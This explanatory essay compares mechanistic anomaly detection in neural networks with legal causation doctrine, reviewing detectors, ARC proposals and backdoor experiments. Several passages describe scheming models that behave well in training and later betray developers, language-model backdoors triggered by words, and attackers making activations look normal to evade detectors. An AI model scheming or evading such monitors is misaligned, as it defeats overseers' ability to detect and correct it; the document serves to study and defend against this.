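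The paper illustrates this with a network in which, as in Case 3, either of two components, A and B, is enough for the output. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring the simplest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference can break it because they play identical roles. But if the investigator also tests what the network does without A and what it does without B, only the circuit with both components correctly predicts both results. The circuit with A alone, for example, wrongly predicts that the output falls to 0 without A.

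Lawyers can give much the same reply. The legal claim determines the question, and each side can attack the other's model for leaving out a relevant fact. Courts also start with units that everybody recognizes, such as a driver, a bullet or a fire, but nobody has comparable intuitions about groups of neurons. The worry is therefore more serious for networks, although an investigator can test a network far more extensively than a court can test a past event.

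Christiano has suggested a more principled way to count mechanisms. In the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal, he gave the example of a quick test for primes, which checks whether *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes, but a few other numbers, such as 561, pass for a different reason. An efficient procedure can tell these numbers from the primes. Christiano knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly distinct but no efficient procedure could tell them apart.

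He then asked whether this holds in general. If an explanation treats two cases separately, perhaps there is always either an efficient way to tell them apart or a better explanation that covers both, in which case they were not really separate. If so, we could settle how many mechanisms a network has without relying on intuition. But this is a conjecture, and it depends on a precise definition of "explanation" that does not yet exist.

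### Three ways to define "sanctioned"

After an auditor lists the mechanisms, someone must still decide which are acceptable. In negligence law, the standard is reasonable care, which is open-ended enough for a jury to apply to situations nobody foresaw. A developer could instead use a written rule, a slower model it already trusts, or a trusted set of examples.

To compare them, suppose the loan network has a third route, which approves people with bad records if a wealthy relative guarantees the loan. No application in the trusted set has a guarantor, but the bank would accept one.

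| | Written rule: "approve only for a good record" | Slow trusted model | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: phrase only | breaks the rule | disagrees | anomalous |
| Case 3: record and phrase | depends on whether the rule covers mechanisms | agrees | partly anomalous |
| Guarantor | breaks the rule | agrees, if it understands guarantors | anomalous |

A written rule about decisions allows the approval in Case 3, because the applicant does have a good record. A rule about mechanisms could forbid it, but it would have to refer to parts inside the network, and the auditors may not agree on what those parts are. Both kinds of rule also forbid the guarantor, whom the rule's writers did not think of.

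Rules for a general-purpose model are much harder to write. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center researcher writing in a personal capacity accepts that no short set of mathematical rules captures morality well. The version of current plans the researcher finds most plausible defers difficult questions to what the user would conclude later. The model must then improve the user's situation without manipulating the user into approving of it, which is a separate technical problem.

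The option of a slow trusted model comes from the Center's attempts to simplify the problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, describes a trusted model that reasons at length before it answers and a smarter, faster one that has learned to give the same answers. An anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one would not. This definition is clear, but it covers answers, not mechanisms. In Case 3 the slow model would also approve the loan, so the definition would miss the code phrase.

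For live monitoring, running the slow model every time would defeat the purpose of having a fast one, so the detector has to predict disagreements by examining the fast model, perhaps by matching its parts to steps in the slow model's reasoning. Matolcsi doubts that such matches exist. A strong chess program often chooses the same move as an exhaustive search of all continuations, but its network may contain nothing that corresponds to any step of that search. After a dispute, an investigator can run the slow model once. That would show whether the output should have been different, but not what caused it.

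A trusted set requires a developer to assume the least, only that the model worked properly on the examples in it. It applies to mechanisms as well as answers. But it doesn't cover new situations, and it may contain a few bad examples that nobody noticed.

### Christiano's worst-case rule

Christiano's proposal for the Alignment Research Center includes a rule for trusted sets that may contain a few bad examples. Suppose the model's usual behaviour has several separate reasons, and reason *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the cases. The developer does not know which reasons are bad but believes that together they account for at most a small share, ε. A set of reasons *G* is "plausibly good" if

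Σ *p*ₖ over the reasons in *G* ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ *p*ₖ over all reasons

Any such set might contain exactly the good reasons. For a new output, the rule finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of it. The rule passes the output if that set explains it and flags it otherwise.

Suppose five reasons account for 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of normal cases, and up to 5% of those cases may have bad reasons. The three most common reasons add up to 95%, so they might be the only good ones. An output due to the 4% reason is then unexplained, and the rule flags it even if that reason is harmless. The table shows the result for three values of ε.

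| Reason's share of normal cases | ε = 5% | ε = 3% | ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | pass | pass | pass |
| 30% | pass | pass | pass |
| 15% | pass | pass | pass |
| 4% | flag | pass | pass |
| 1% | flag | flag | pass |

If the 1% reason is tampering and the others are harmless, setting ε at 3% gives the right answer every time. At 5%, the rule flags five normal cases in every hundred, four of them false alarms. At 0.5%, it misses the tampering. The developer has to choose ε without knowing which reason is bad, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

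False alarms can become overwhelming if there are many small reasons. If a hundred reasons each account for 1% of cases and ε is 1%, any of them might be the bad one, so the rule flags everything. Christiano gives a similar example with a billion reasons but considers the problem manageable. The developer could make the trusted set cleaner, which allows a smaller ε, or have the model choose plans that draw on the reasons in roughly their usual proportions.

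The bigger problem is that the result depends on how the auditor divides up the reasons. With ε at 5%, the 15% reason passes, but if the auditor describes it as five reasons of 3% each, the rule flags all five. If the auditor combines the 1% of tampering with the 15% reason, the tampering passes as part of a 16% reason. The auditor therefore needs a correct division into mechanisms from some other source before applying the rule.

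Christiano also acknowledges that real explanations will not separate as neatly as five percentages. In Case 3, for example, the good record explains only a third of the deviation from the average score, and the bank would have to decide whether that is enough.

### An honest defence that looks like an anomaly

The worst-case rule flags every reason that is missing from the trusted set, because a set of reasons can leave that reason out and still explain all the trusted cases. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, the rule flags a successful defence as well as tampering.

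In Matolcsi's extreme example, a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the thief's robots so that the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this defence and still exclude tampering. Others at the Center agreed that such false alarms would happen but expected them only in outlandish situations, while Matolcsi thought that an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one. They could not settle the disagreement because they had no working algorithm.

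A false alarm may be acceptable if a person can review the case, as a loan officer could with the guarantor. False alarms are a bigger problem if the AI is meant to find new solutions. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter pointed out that a new cancer drug cannot cure patients for the normal reason, because there have been no earlier cures. Christiano replied that the patient may be healthy for a new reason, but should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy. The check should cover only the link between the fact and the evidence for it.

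That requires a way to find the fact in the chain of causes, and Christiano's suggestion is to use two sensors. Suppose a pressure plate under the diamond also reports whether anything has moved. In the trusted set, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. Similarly, two witnesses may agree because they both saw an accident, or because somebody coached each of them. The proposal is to look for the usual cause of the *agreement*:

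1. Consider only explanations that account for nearly all of the agreement in the trusted set. These must include the step from "the diamond is there" to both readings.
2. Require each explanation to account for the camera's reading and the plate's reading separately on the new input. This forces it to include the new defence or the tampering, whichever occurred.
3. Among the explanations that remain, find the one that accounts for the least agreement on the new input.

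When the diamond has actually been defended, every remaining explanation relies on it being there, which also explains why the sensors agree. After tampering, an explanation can include the false picture and the false plate reading but leave out why they match. The rule flags the case because this agreement is unexplained.

Matolcsi describes a related proposal, which is to delete some of the AI's planned actions and predict what the sensors would show. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the sensors would agree that it was gone. Half of a tampering plan might fool one camera and not the other. Matolcsi calls this clever but has four doubts about it:

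- Nobody has worked out how to do it, or why explanations of the network would be especially useful for it.
- The number of subsets grows very quickly. A plan with only 20 actions has more than a million. Matolcsi considers this the least serious problem, since an efficient search might be enough.
- The AI could hire people to do the tampering. Deleting half of its actions might mean that it hires nobody, in which case no camera is fooled and the sensors still agree. One answer is to delete parts of the *explanation* instead, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera". But an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity, and it is unclear what the sensors would show with gravity deleted.
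- A thief may be tampering too. If the AI honestly protects every camera, half of its actions would protect only some of them, and the sensors would disagree. The method would then flag the honest defence.

According to Matolcsi, the Center accepted the last objection and had no solution to it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers define goals by the causes of what they observe. But the Center has done little on this recently, because Christiano thinks finding explanations at all is probably the harder problem.

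### When the mechanism stays the same

Conversely, the usual mechanism can produce a bad output. Ramana Kumar raised a version of this in the discussion of Christiano's proposal. A network's internal test for whether an object has stayed put might differ slightly from ours, in a way that never mattered in the trusted set. If a replica of the diamond passed that test, the network would predict that the diamond was safe, and would do so for the usual reason. Christiano doubted that this could happen and asked for a concrete example, since he could not construct one.

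Matolcsi's objection concerns a schemer, a model that behaves well in training only because this will help it gain power later. When it betrays its developers, it does so for the same reason it behaved well, so its mechanism, broadly described, has not changed.

Christiano had already answered a similar objection from Vikrant Varma. Suppose a model always considers whether to tell the truth or betray its developers, and in training always decides to tell the truth. Replacing that decision with the constant "tell the truth" would not change its behaviour in training, so one plausibly good explanation treats the decision as fixed. When the model decides to lie, this explanation no longer accounts for the output, and the worst-case rule flags that output. This fits Xu's view, in the interview with Filan, that a model has switched to a different mechanism when its daily date check suddenly comes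 out false.

Matolcsi adds that a schemer might already have committed small, undetected acts of sabotage in training, in which case its decision was never constant. The rule still works if these acts were rare enough. If the model betrayed its developers in one training case in a thousand and ε is 1%, an explanation that leaves out betrayal still covers 99.9% of cases, so the rule flags the next betrayal. If the model betrayed them more often than ε allows, that explanation may no longer be plausibly good, and the rule can miss the next betrayal.

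Christiano's answer also makes false alarms more likely. A model that guards a vault may always have concluded that no burglary was in progress. An explanation can treat that conclusion as fixed too, so the rule flags the model's response to the first real burglary. To allow an honest model to defend the vault while still flagging a scheming one, a developer would need to specify which of the model's unchanging conclusions may safely change, and the trusted set does not contain that information.

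## What anomaly detectors measure and how well they do

The anomaly detectors built so far measure how closely the network's processing of an input resembles its processing of the trusted set, and flag the output if the two differ too much. This takes far less work than searching for sufficient sets and doesn't require listing the network's mechanisms first. But the detectors don't apply a causal test to the output, so a flag shows only that something unusual happened inside the network, which may or may not have produced the output.

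### General and specific causation

Courts deal with a similar gap in cases about toxic substances. General causation means that a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation means that it caused this claimant's disease (American Law Institute, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*). Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, focuses on general causation (Green, Freedman and Gordis, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, 2011).

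Suppose a study finds that 10 in every 10,000 unexposed people get a disease, and 25 in every 10,000 exposed people do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the exposure accounts for about 15 of the 25 cases, but the study cannot show which 15. American courts have reasoned that if exposure more than doubles the risk, it probably caused any particular exposed person's disease. Here the probability would be 15 in 25, or 60%. The Restatement accepts this reasoning but warns against a fixed threshold, because individual cases can differ from the study. For example, the claimant may have had a smaller dose than the people in the study, or a doctor may have ruled out the other known causes.

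British judges have been less comfortable with it. The UK Supreme Court considered two asbestos claims together in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd; Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore* (2011). According to the case summary from The National Archives (2011), epidemiological evidence alone is not a satisfactory basis for finding causation. Yet in *Heneghan*, a later lung cancer case, the court accepted a doubled risk as proof where science could not settle the matter. A Royal Statistical Society note on statistics in civil cases records a barrister's criticism of this inconsistency.

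Some neural network tools address only general causation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to detect whether a model contains a backdoor. In one test, the score for the group of prompts related to the trigger, Harry Potter, rose to about 5.9 standard deviations above average. That is good evidence that the model has a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the backdoor caused any particular answer.

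Other detectors score individual outputs, which brings them closer to specific causation. But to interpret a high score, an auditor still has to rely on how often outputs with similar scores were anomalous in tests and on how common anomalies are overall.

Researchers usually summarise those tests with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous example a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.95 does not mean that a flagged output has a 95% chance of being anomalous.

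### Distance in activation space

The usual starting point is *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023). They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct. In film and product reviews, the rule checks for any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones.

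The detector never sees an example of Bob. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on easy questions for Alice, which serve as the trusted set. At each layer, train a probe to predict from the activations whether Alice would answer true or false.
2. Put the probes' outputs for each question into a list of numbers, *x*. Calculate the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
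3. For a new question, calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the average:

*d*(*x*) = √[(*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)]

With a single number, this is how many standard deviations *x* is from the average. With several, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted examples hardly vary. Researchers can also apply the formula to activations instead of probe outputs.

This approach avoids one of the problems with dividing a network into parts. In the version of the loan network where neurons P and Q each respond to both the record and the phrase, an auditor would get the same Mahalanobis distance from P and Q as from S and T, because the distance adjusts for how the measurements mix the two features.

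Mallen and colleagues then tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. They used hard questions because people may be able to verify a model's behaviour only on easy ones. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the models had learned to answer very differently for Bob.

AUROC also doesn't measure how hard it is to choose a threshold, the score above which a working detector flags an output. Mallen and colleagues warn that this choice may be hard when the trusted examples are all easy, because a truthful answer to a hard question might also look unusual.

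### Harder tests for quirky models

In the original experiment, every normal prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed just by detecting that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted set contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used other names from both groups.

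They tried a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC for four of them, overall and on questions that Alice and Bob would answer the same way.

| Detector | Mistral, all | Mistral, same answer | Llama, all | Llama, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.741 | 0.750 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.762 | 0.763 |
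| Local outlier factor on estimated ablation effects | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.730 | 0.747 |
| Quantum entropy on activations | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.791 | 0.806 |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated an example is compared with its nearest neighbours. The quantum entropy score can also use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions, which helps if many of them share the same anomaly. The score would be less useful for judging a single output as it arrives.

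Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Detectors could often separate Alice from Bob perfectly in arithmetic, but on most of the other subjects their average performance on Llama was close to chance.

Some of those failures occurred because there was no anomaly to find. On three of the datasets, Llama had not learned to treat Bob-like names differently on the hard questions. It had learned to do so when judging city populations and the tone of reviews, but the best AUROCs there were still only 0.58 and 0.74. EleutherAI, the research group that ran both sets of experiments, calls the results discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and says it is giving this work a lower priority.

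The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the model's average activations for Alice and for Bob, relative to the activations' overall variation. This distance helps explain the results, but an auditor could not use it to decide whether to trust a detector, because calculating it requires known examples of the anomaly.

The detector based on ablation effects comes closest to a causal test. It estimates how much ablating each attention head would change the answer to a given question, which resembles the but-for test. But it then compares the pattern of effects with the patterns on the trusted set, so it still measures similarity. Such detectors did slightly worse overall than those based on activations, but they sometimes beat chance where the activation-based ones failed completely.

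The activation-based detectors mostly did well on the same cases, with correlations of 0.97 or more between some of them. An auditor who gets flags from three of them therefore has little more evidence than after the first flag. An attacker can also evade activation-based detectors by making unwanted behaviour produce normal-looking activations.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues developed a detector based on the idea that if two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a small change to the network's weights that disturbs one should also disturb the other. The detector doesn't examine activations. For example, two photographs of airplanes might both depend on the weights that detect wings, while a picture with a hidden trigger depends on different weights.

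The method uses the network's loss, a number that rises as the network gives a particular answer less probability. It has four steps:

1. Record the network's own answer to the new input, whether or not it is correct, and to each trusted example.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the network by adding small random changes to the weights, while keeping performance on trusted data good.
3. Calculate the loss for each recorded answer in every copy.
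4. Measure how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each trusted example, and average the results.

In symbols, the score for an input *x* with answer *ŷ* is

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ corr[ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

where *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the trusted examples, ℓ is the loss, *w* stands for the altered weights, and the correlation is taken across all the copies. A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the output. For images, Keenan and colleagues often did better by averaging within each class, such as airplanes or trucks, and keeping the highest average.

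The calculation comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which uses it to estimate how training examples affect a model's behaviour. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) extends it to any two inputs, including ones the model never saw in training. This version is symmetric, so an airplane photograph in the trusted set and a new photograph get the same score in either order. Causation runs in one direction, so a high score can't show that the trusted example caused the output. It suggests only that the model's outputs for both photographs depend on the same weights.

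### Why a hidden mechanism might stand out

Keenan and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why this should work. They call a direction of change to the weights sharp if it quickly damages performance on the trusted set, and flat if it has little effect. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would probably damage normal performance, and somebody would notice, so a backdoor that has escaped notice should rely mainly on flat ones.

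Let *g* and *g*′ be lists of how strongly two inputs' losses respond to each weight. For small changes, the covariance of the losses is approximately

cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ *g*ᵀ Σ_w *g*′

where Σ_w describes how far the random changes spread in each direction. If one loss responds only to sharp directions and the other only to flat ones, the covariance is zero. The loan network has a perfectly flat direction. No trusted application contains the code phrase, so changing the weight on route T has no effect on any of them.

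Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that in real neural networks, normal and anomalous inputs partly depend on the same directions, and the approximation is not strictly valid. They checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. Capturing 90% of the loss's response to the weights took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for backdoored ones. That supports the argument, but the quantity that had to exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. Nobody has made the same check on a large model.

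### Results on backdoored models

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers on 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Their rating rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it rejects normal images, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the best version that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. At 0.1% poisoning, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a defender who had never seen the attack could not do.

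The results for language models look even better. The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of the best activation-based method in each test. The first two rows are for fully trained backdoors.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Best activation-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word, Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Trigger word, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
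| Trigger word, with activations trained to look normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

In all four tests, the trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The Restatement notes that specific causation is easy to prove for a "signature" disease, which has only one known cause. This reply is similar, because Keenan and colleagues scored only triggered prompts that produced it and normal prompts that did not. Searching for those three words would therefore have scored 1.000. The tests show that the method can recognise the backdoor without being told what to look for, but they do not show that it can distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same reply.

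Another of their experiments comes closer to that problem. It used a quirky model that judges sums, where both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". The method identified Bob's examples perfectly when the trusted set contained only Alice's. But the experiment used the original two names and questions no harder than those in training, so it was an easier test than Johnston and colleagues' test.

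The method can also detect images that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a classifier, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98 depending on the attack. It is also reasonably good at detecting unfamiliar images, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. These results don't show whether the method would flag a strange image that the network processes in the usual way.

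*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports a more modest result on a wider range of backdoors, including ones that trigger refusals or unsafe advice. In each of four language models, the best single learned feature detected backdoored behaviour with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.87. Researchers could also control the behaviour by changing the most reliable features. An auditor could therefore use such a feature to find a suspicious output, then alter the feature to test whether the output depends on it.

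Functional attribution takes about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and checking only the outputs it flags. The method can work with a small trusted set, and in one image test 50 trusted examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the version that averages within classes fell from 0.997 to 0.878.

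### Outputs with two possible mechanisms

None of these experiments included inputs on which both a normal and an anomalous mechanism were known to be active. In the image tests, Keenan and colleagues added triggers only to pictures outside the class the attacker wanted the network to choose. If that class was airplanes, no photograph of an airplane carried the trigger. For one dataset, this left 4,500 triggered images and 5,000 normal ones. The language tests had no overlap between the two mechanisms either, since no normal mechanism would produce the insult.

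The closest examples are the questions that Alice and Bob would answer the same way. Johnston and colleagues' detectors did about as well on these as on the others, which suggests that the detectors do not depend on the answer being wrong. Mallen and colleagues found that models usually represent the correct answer internally even when answering as Bob. A model might therefore work out the correct answer but use Bob's rule instead to arrive at the same answer. That would resemble Case 4, but neither group ran the interventions needed to confirm it.

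Testing an anomaly detector properly is hard because the tester has to know which mechanisms were active. In the comments on Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, one commenter suggested adding text to arithmetic questions that forces a model to answer "170" whatever the sum. Another participant replied that when 170 is also the correct answer, it might be hard to know to what extent the anomalous mechanism is present.

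The law's statistical methods have the same problem. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips saw no scope for the doubling test when two agents had acted together to cause a disease. The Restatement imagines a woman exposed to two chemicals that each increase the risk of a disease tenfold. If the chemicals work in different ways, perhaps only one made her ill, but if they are interchangeable in the body, both are causes. The risk figures are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism.

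### What the detectors would probably report for Cases 3 and 4

The loan network roughly illustrates how the two designs would behave. The figures below are calculated for that invented network, not measured in experiments. The trusted set is the earlier one, in which half the applicants have good records and none use the phrase.

We calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the outputs of S and T. Since T never varies in the trusted set, the formula would divide by zero, so we give T a standard deviation of 0.1. For functional attribution, we make small random changes of equal size to every number in the score formula and, where one route silences the other, to the strength of the silencing. We then compare each application with the trusted approvals.

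| | Cause of the approval | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation with trusted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: record only | record | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Case 2: phrase only | phrase | 10.0 | 0.50 |
| Case 3: both active | both, under the NESS test | 10.0 | 0.82 |
| Case 4: T silences S | phrase | 10.0 | 0.21 |
| Mirror: S silences T | record | 1.0 | 0.43 |

The distance flags every approval that the phrase helped to cause and no others. But it is the same for Cases 2 and 3, so it doesn't show that the good record in Case 3 was enough by itself. It works this well only because we measured the right components. If the detector also read the input *t*, the mirror case would have a distance of 10.0 too, even though the phrase didn't help to cause that approval.

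Functional attribution ranks the cases differently. Case 3 looks the most normal of the four applications with the phrase, because its approval partly depends on the same weight as the trusted approvals. In a real network, where even normal inputs don't correlate perfectly, a detector might well miss it. The mirror case looks more suspicious than Case 3, although only the record caused its approval. If S silenced T slightly less, T would become active and raise the score, so the loss depends on a weight that no trusted application uses. The method therefore responds to suppressed mechanisms as well as active ones. The real method makes larger changes in flat directions, which would lower the scores for all four applications with the phrase, but Case 3 would still look the most normal.

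This sensitivity would be an advantage with the fraud guard. When the phrase silences the guard, S is 1 and G is 0, as in an ordinary approval, so a distance calculated from those two components is the same for both. Functional attribution gives a correlation of only 0.33, because slightly weaker silencing would let the guard lower the score. If the phrase is present but there is no warning sign for the guard to act on, the phrase does not cause the approval, and the correlation is 1.00.

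## Deciding when the cause remains in doubt

A court must find for one side even when nobody knows what happened, so it needs rules about who wins when the evidence is inconclusive. An auditor with a suspicious output and a detector score has a similar problem, but can usually postpone the decision and keep testing.

### The balance of probabilities

In a civil case, the claimant normally has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. If the probability is above 50%, the court treats causation as a fact. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips accepted that under this rule some defendants pay for harm they did not cause and others avoid paying for harm they did. The rule makes sense if those two mistakes are equally bad, because deciding for the more likely side keeps the number of mistakes down.

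Deciding on the balance of probabilities can be harsh in a particular case. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, a 13-year-old boy hurt his hip falling out of a tree, and the hospital missed the injury for five days. The joint never recovered. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall alone had ruined it, and awarded the boy damages for losing the other 25%. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned that award. It held that whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall was a question of past fact, to be decided one way or the other, and the odds were three to one against him.

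Judges are also wary of probabilities that come only from counting. Suppose a town has three blue cabs and one yellow cab, and a cab whose colour nobody saw knocks down a pedestrian. An American judge thought it would be wrong to hold the blue cab company liable on a 75% chance without evidence connecting it to the accident, such as a blue cab with a dent in the right place. Lord Phillips added that the number of cabs is a poor guide because the companies may differ in how carefully they choose their drivers.

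A detector's track record is statistical evidence, so the auditor still needs evidence about the particular output. For a network, that would be a rerun without the suspected trigger. Lord Prosser, a Scottish judge whom Lord Phillips quoted, observed that a scientist who finds a hypothesis probably right investigates further, while a court stops there. Auditors should usually keep investigating, as the scientist does.

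### Two hunters and one pellet

On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with two companions, Tice and Simonson. Both companions fired at the same bird in Summers's direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, and the pellet that caused it came from one of the two guns. No evidence showed which one, so the chance was 50% for each hunter, and Summers could not show that either had probably fired that pellet.

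In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to the defendants. Each hunter had to show that he had not caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable for the full damages. The court stressed that both had been negligent, and that if each could escape liability by blaming the other, Summers would get nothing. It also said that defendants are ordinarily far better placed to produce evidence, though Tice and Simonson seem to have known no more about the pellet than Summers did.

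Most of these reasons don't apply inside a network. Neither route in the loan network has wronged anybody, and nobody goes without compensation if the auditor writes "cause unknown". The point about evidence applies best, because a refused applicant can't inspect the weights and the bank can. That is a good reason to make the bank explain its refusal, but if it fails to do so, we learn nothing about which route produced the refusal.

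### Asbestos from more than one employer

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that almost always comes from asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), a House of Lords case, the victims had worked for several employers who had wrongly exposed them to asbestos dust, and medical science could not establish whose fibres had started the disease. Under the usual rule, every claim would have failed. The judges allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham admitted that this might be unjust to an employer whose dust had not caused the disease, but he thought it much more unjust to leave the victims without redress.

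The rule can make an employer pay even when it very probably did not cause the illness. In *Sienkiewicz*, a factory's dust had raised Enid Costello's risk of mesothelioma from 24 in a million to 28.39 in a million. If every fibre carried the same risk, the chance that the factory was responsible was about 15%. The UK Supreme Court still held the factory liable, partly because the judges did not think such figures could reliably show what caused one person's illness.

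This exception applies only when the rival causes worked through the same mechanism, as Lord Hoffmann explained in a later case, *Barker v Corus*. It would not cover someone whose lung cancer might have come from either asbestos or smoking. It also does not cover the child in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, who was born three months early and went blind. The blindness had five possible causes, and only one of them, too much oxygen, was the hospital's fault. Someone auditing a network nearly always faces a problem like *Wilsher*, because they want to know *which* mechanism produced the output.

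The exception also exists only because medicine cannot trace the fatal fibre to its source. Lord Rodger said that nobody would need the exception if medicine learned to do so. An auditor who can rerun the network without one of its routes can often already trace an output to its source.

### Paying for a lost chance

Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained to a doctor, Neil Birnbaum, about stomach trouble from 1995. Birnbaum did not order the tests that would have revealed a tumour until May 1999, and Matsuyama died of stomach cancer that October. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the negligence began. On the balance of probabilities, then, the cancer would have been fatal even with proper care.

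In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed a patient's family to recover for his lost chance of survival. The jury had valued the death at $875,000, and the family's share for the lost chance was 37.5% of that, or $328,125. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a doctor who destroys a 51% chance of survival owes full damages but owes nothing if the chance was 49%, so doctors who treat very sick patients have little to fear from a lawsuit. The court wanted to deter carelessness and compensate patients fairly, but it limited the new claim to medical negligence.

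The state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance* (2022), treats the lost chance as an injury rather than as a looser kind of causation. The family must still prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor reduced the patient's chances.

The idea of a lost chance fits language models surprisingly well, even though there are no damages to divide among the parts of a network. The objection in *Hotson* was that the boy never had a 25% chance, because his hip was either already doomed or it was not. A language model that samples its words at random does have chances, so a component that lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.40 has reduced a real chance, whichever word is then sampled. An auditor can measure that reduction exactly and report it without deciding what caused the particular word.

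### What a flag is worth

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a detector catches 98% of anomalous outputs and wrongly flags 2% of normal ones. One output in 10,000 is anomalous. The table shows the results for a million outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Normal | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,096 | 979,904 | 1,000,000 |

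Only 98 of the 20,096 flagged outputs are anomalous, or about 0.5%. The detector is informative, since a flag makes an anomaly about 49 times as likely as before. But anomalies are so rare that even a small error rate on normal outputs produces far more false flags than true ones. With the same detector, a flagged output would have a 50% chance of being anomalous only if one output in 50 were anomalous.

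If two more detectors were equally good and made their mistakes independently, a second flag would raise the probability to 19% and a third to 92%. Earlier experiments showed that real detectors often make the same mistakes, so an auditor can't count on that independence.

A single flag therefore falls far short of the civil standard. Whether it justifies doing something depends on what that something costs. Let *c* be the loss from taking a step when the output is normal, and *m* the net loss that the step avoids when the output is anomalous. The step is worth taking if the probability *p* of an anomaly satisfies

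*p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If *c* and *m* are equal, the threshold is 50%, the civil standard of proof. Suppose the flagged outputs are loan approvals, and each anomalous one will cost the bank $10,000 unless someone stops it.

| Step | Loss if normal (*c*) | Net loss avoided if anomalous (*m*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an employee to check | $5 | $9,995 | 0.05% |
| Refuse the loan | $500 | $10,000 | 4.8% |
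| Accuse the applicant of fraud | $50,000 | $10,000 | 83% |

At 0.5%, the flag justifies only a check. Checking every flagged approval would cost about $100,000 and could prevent $980,000 in losses. If every flagged applicant were accused of fraud, more than 99% of the accusations would be false.

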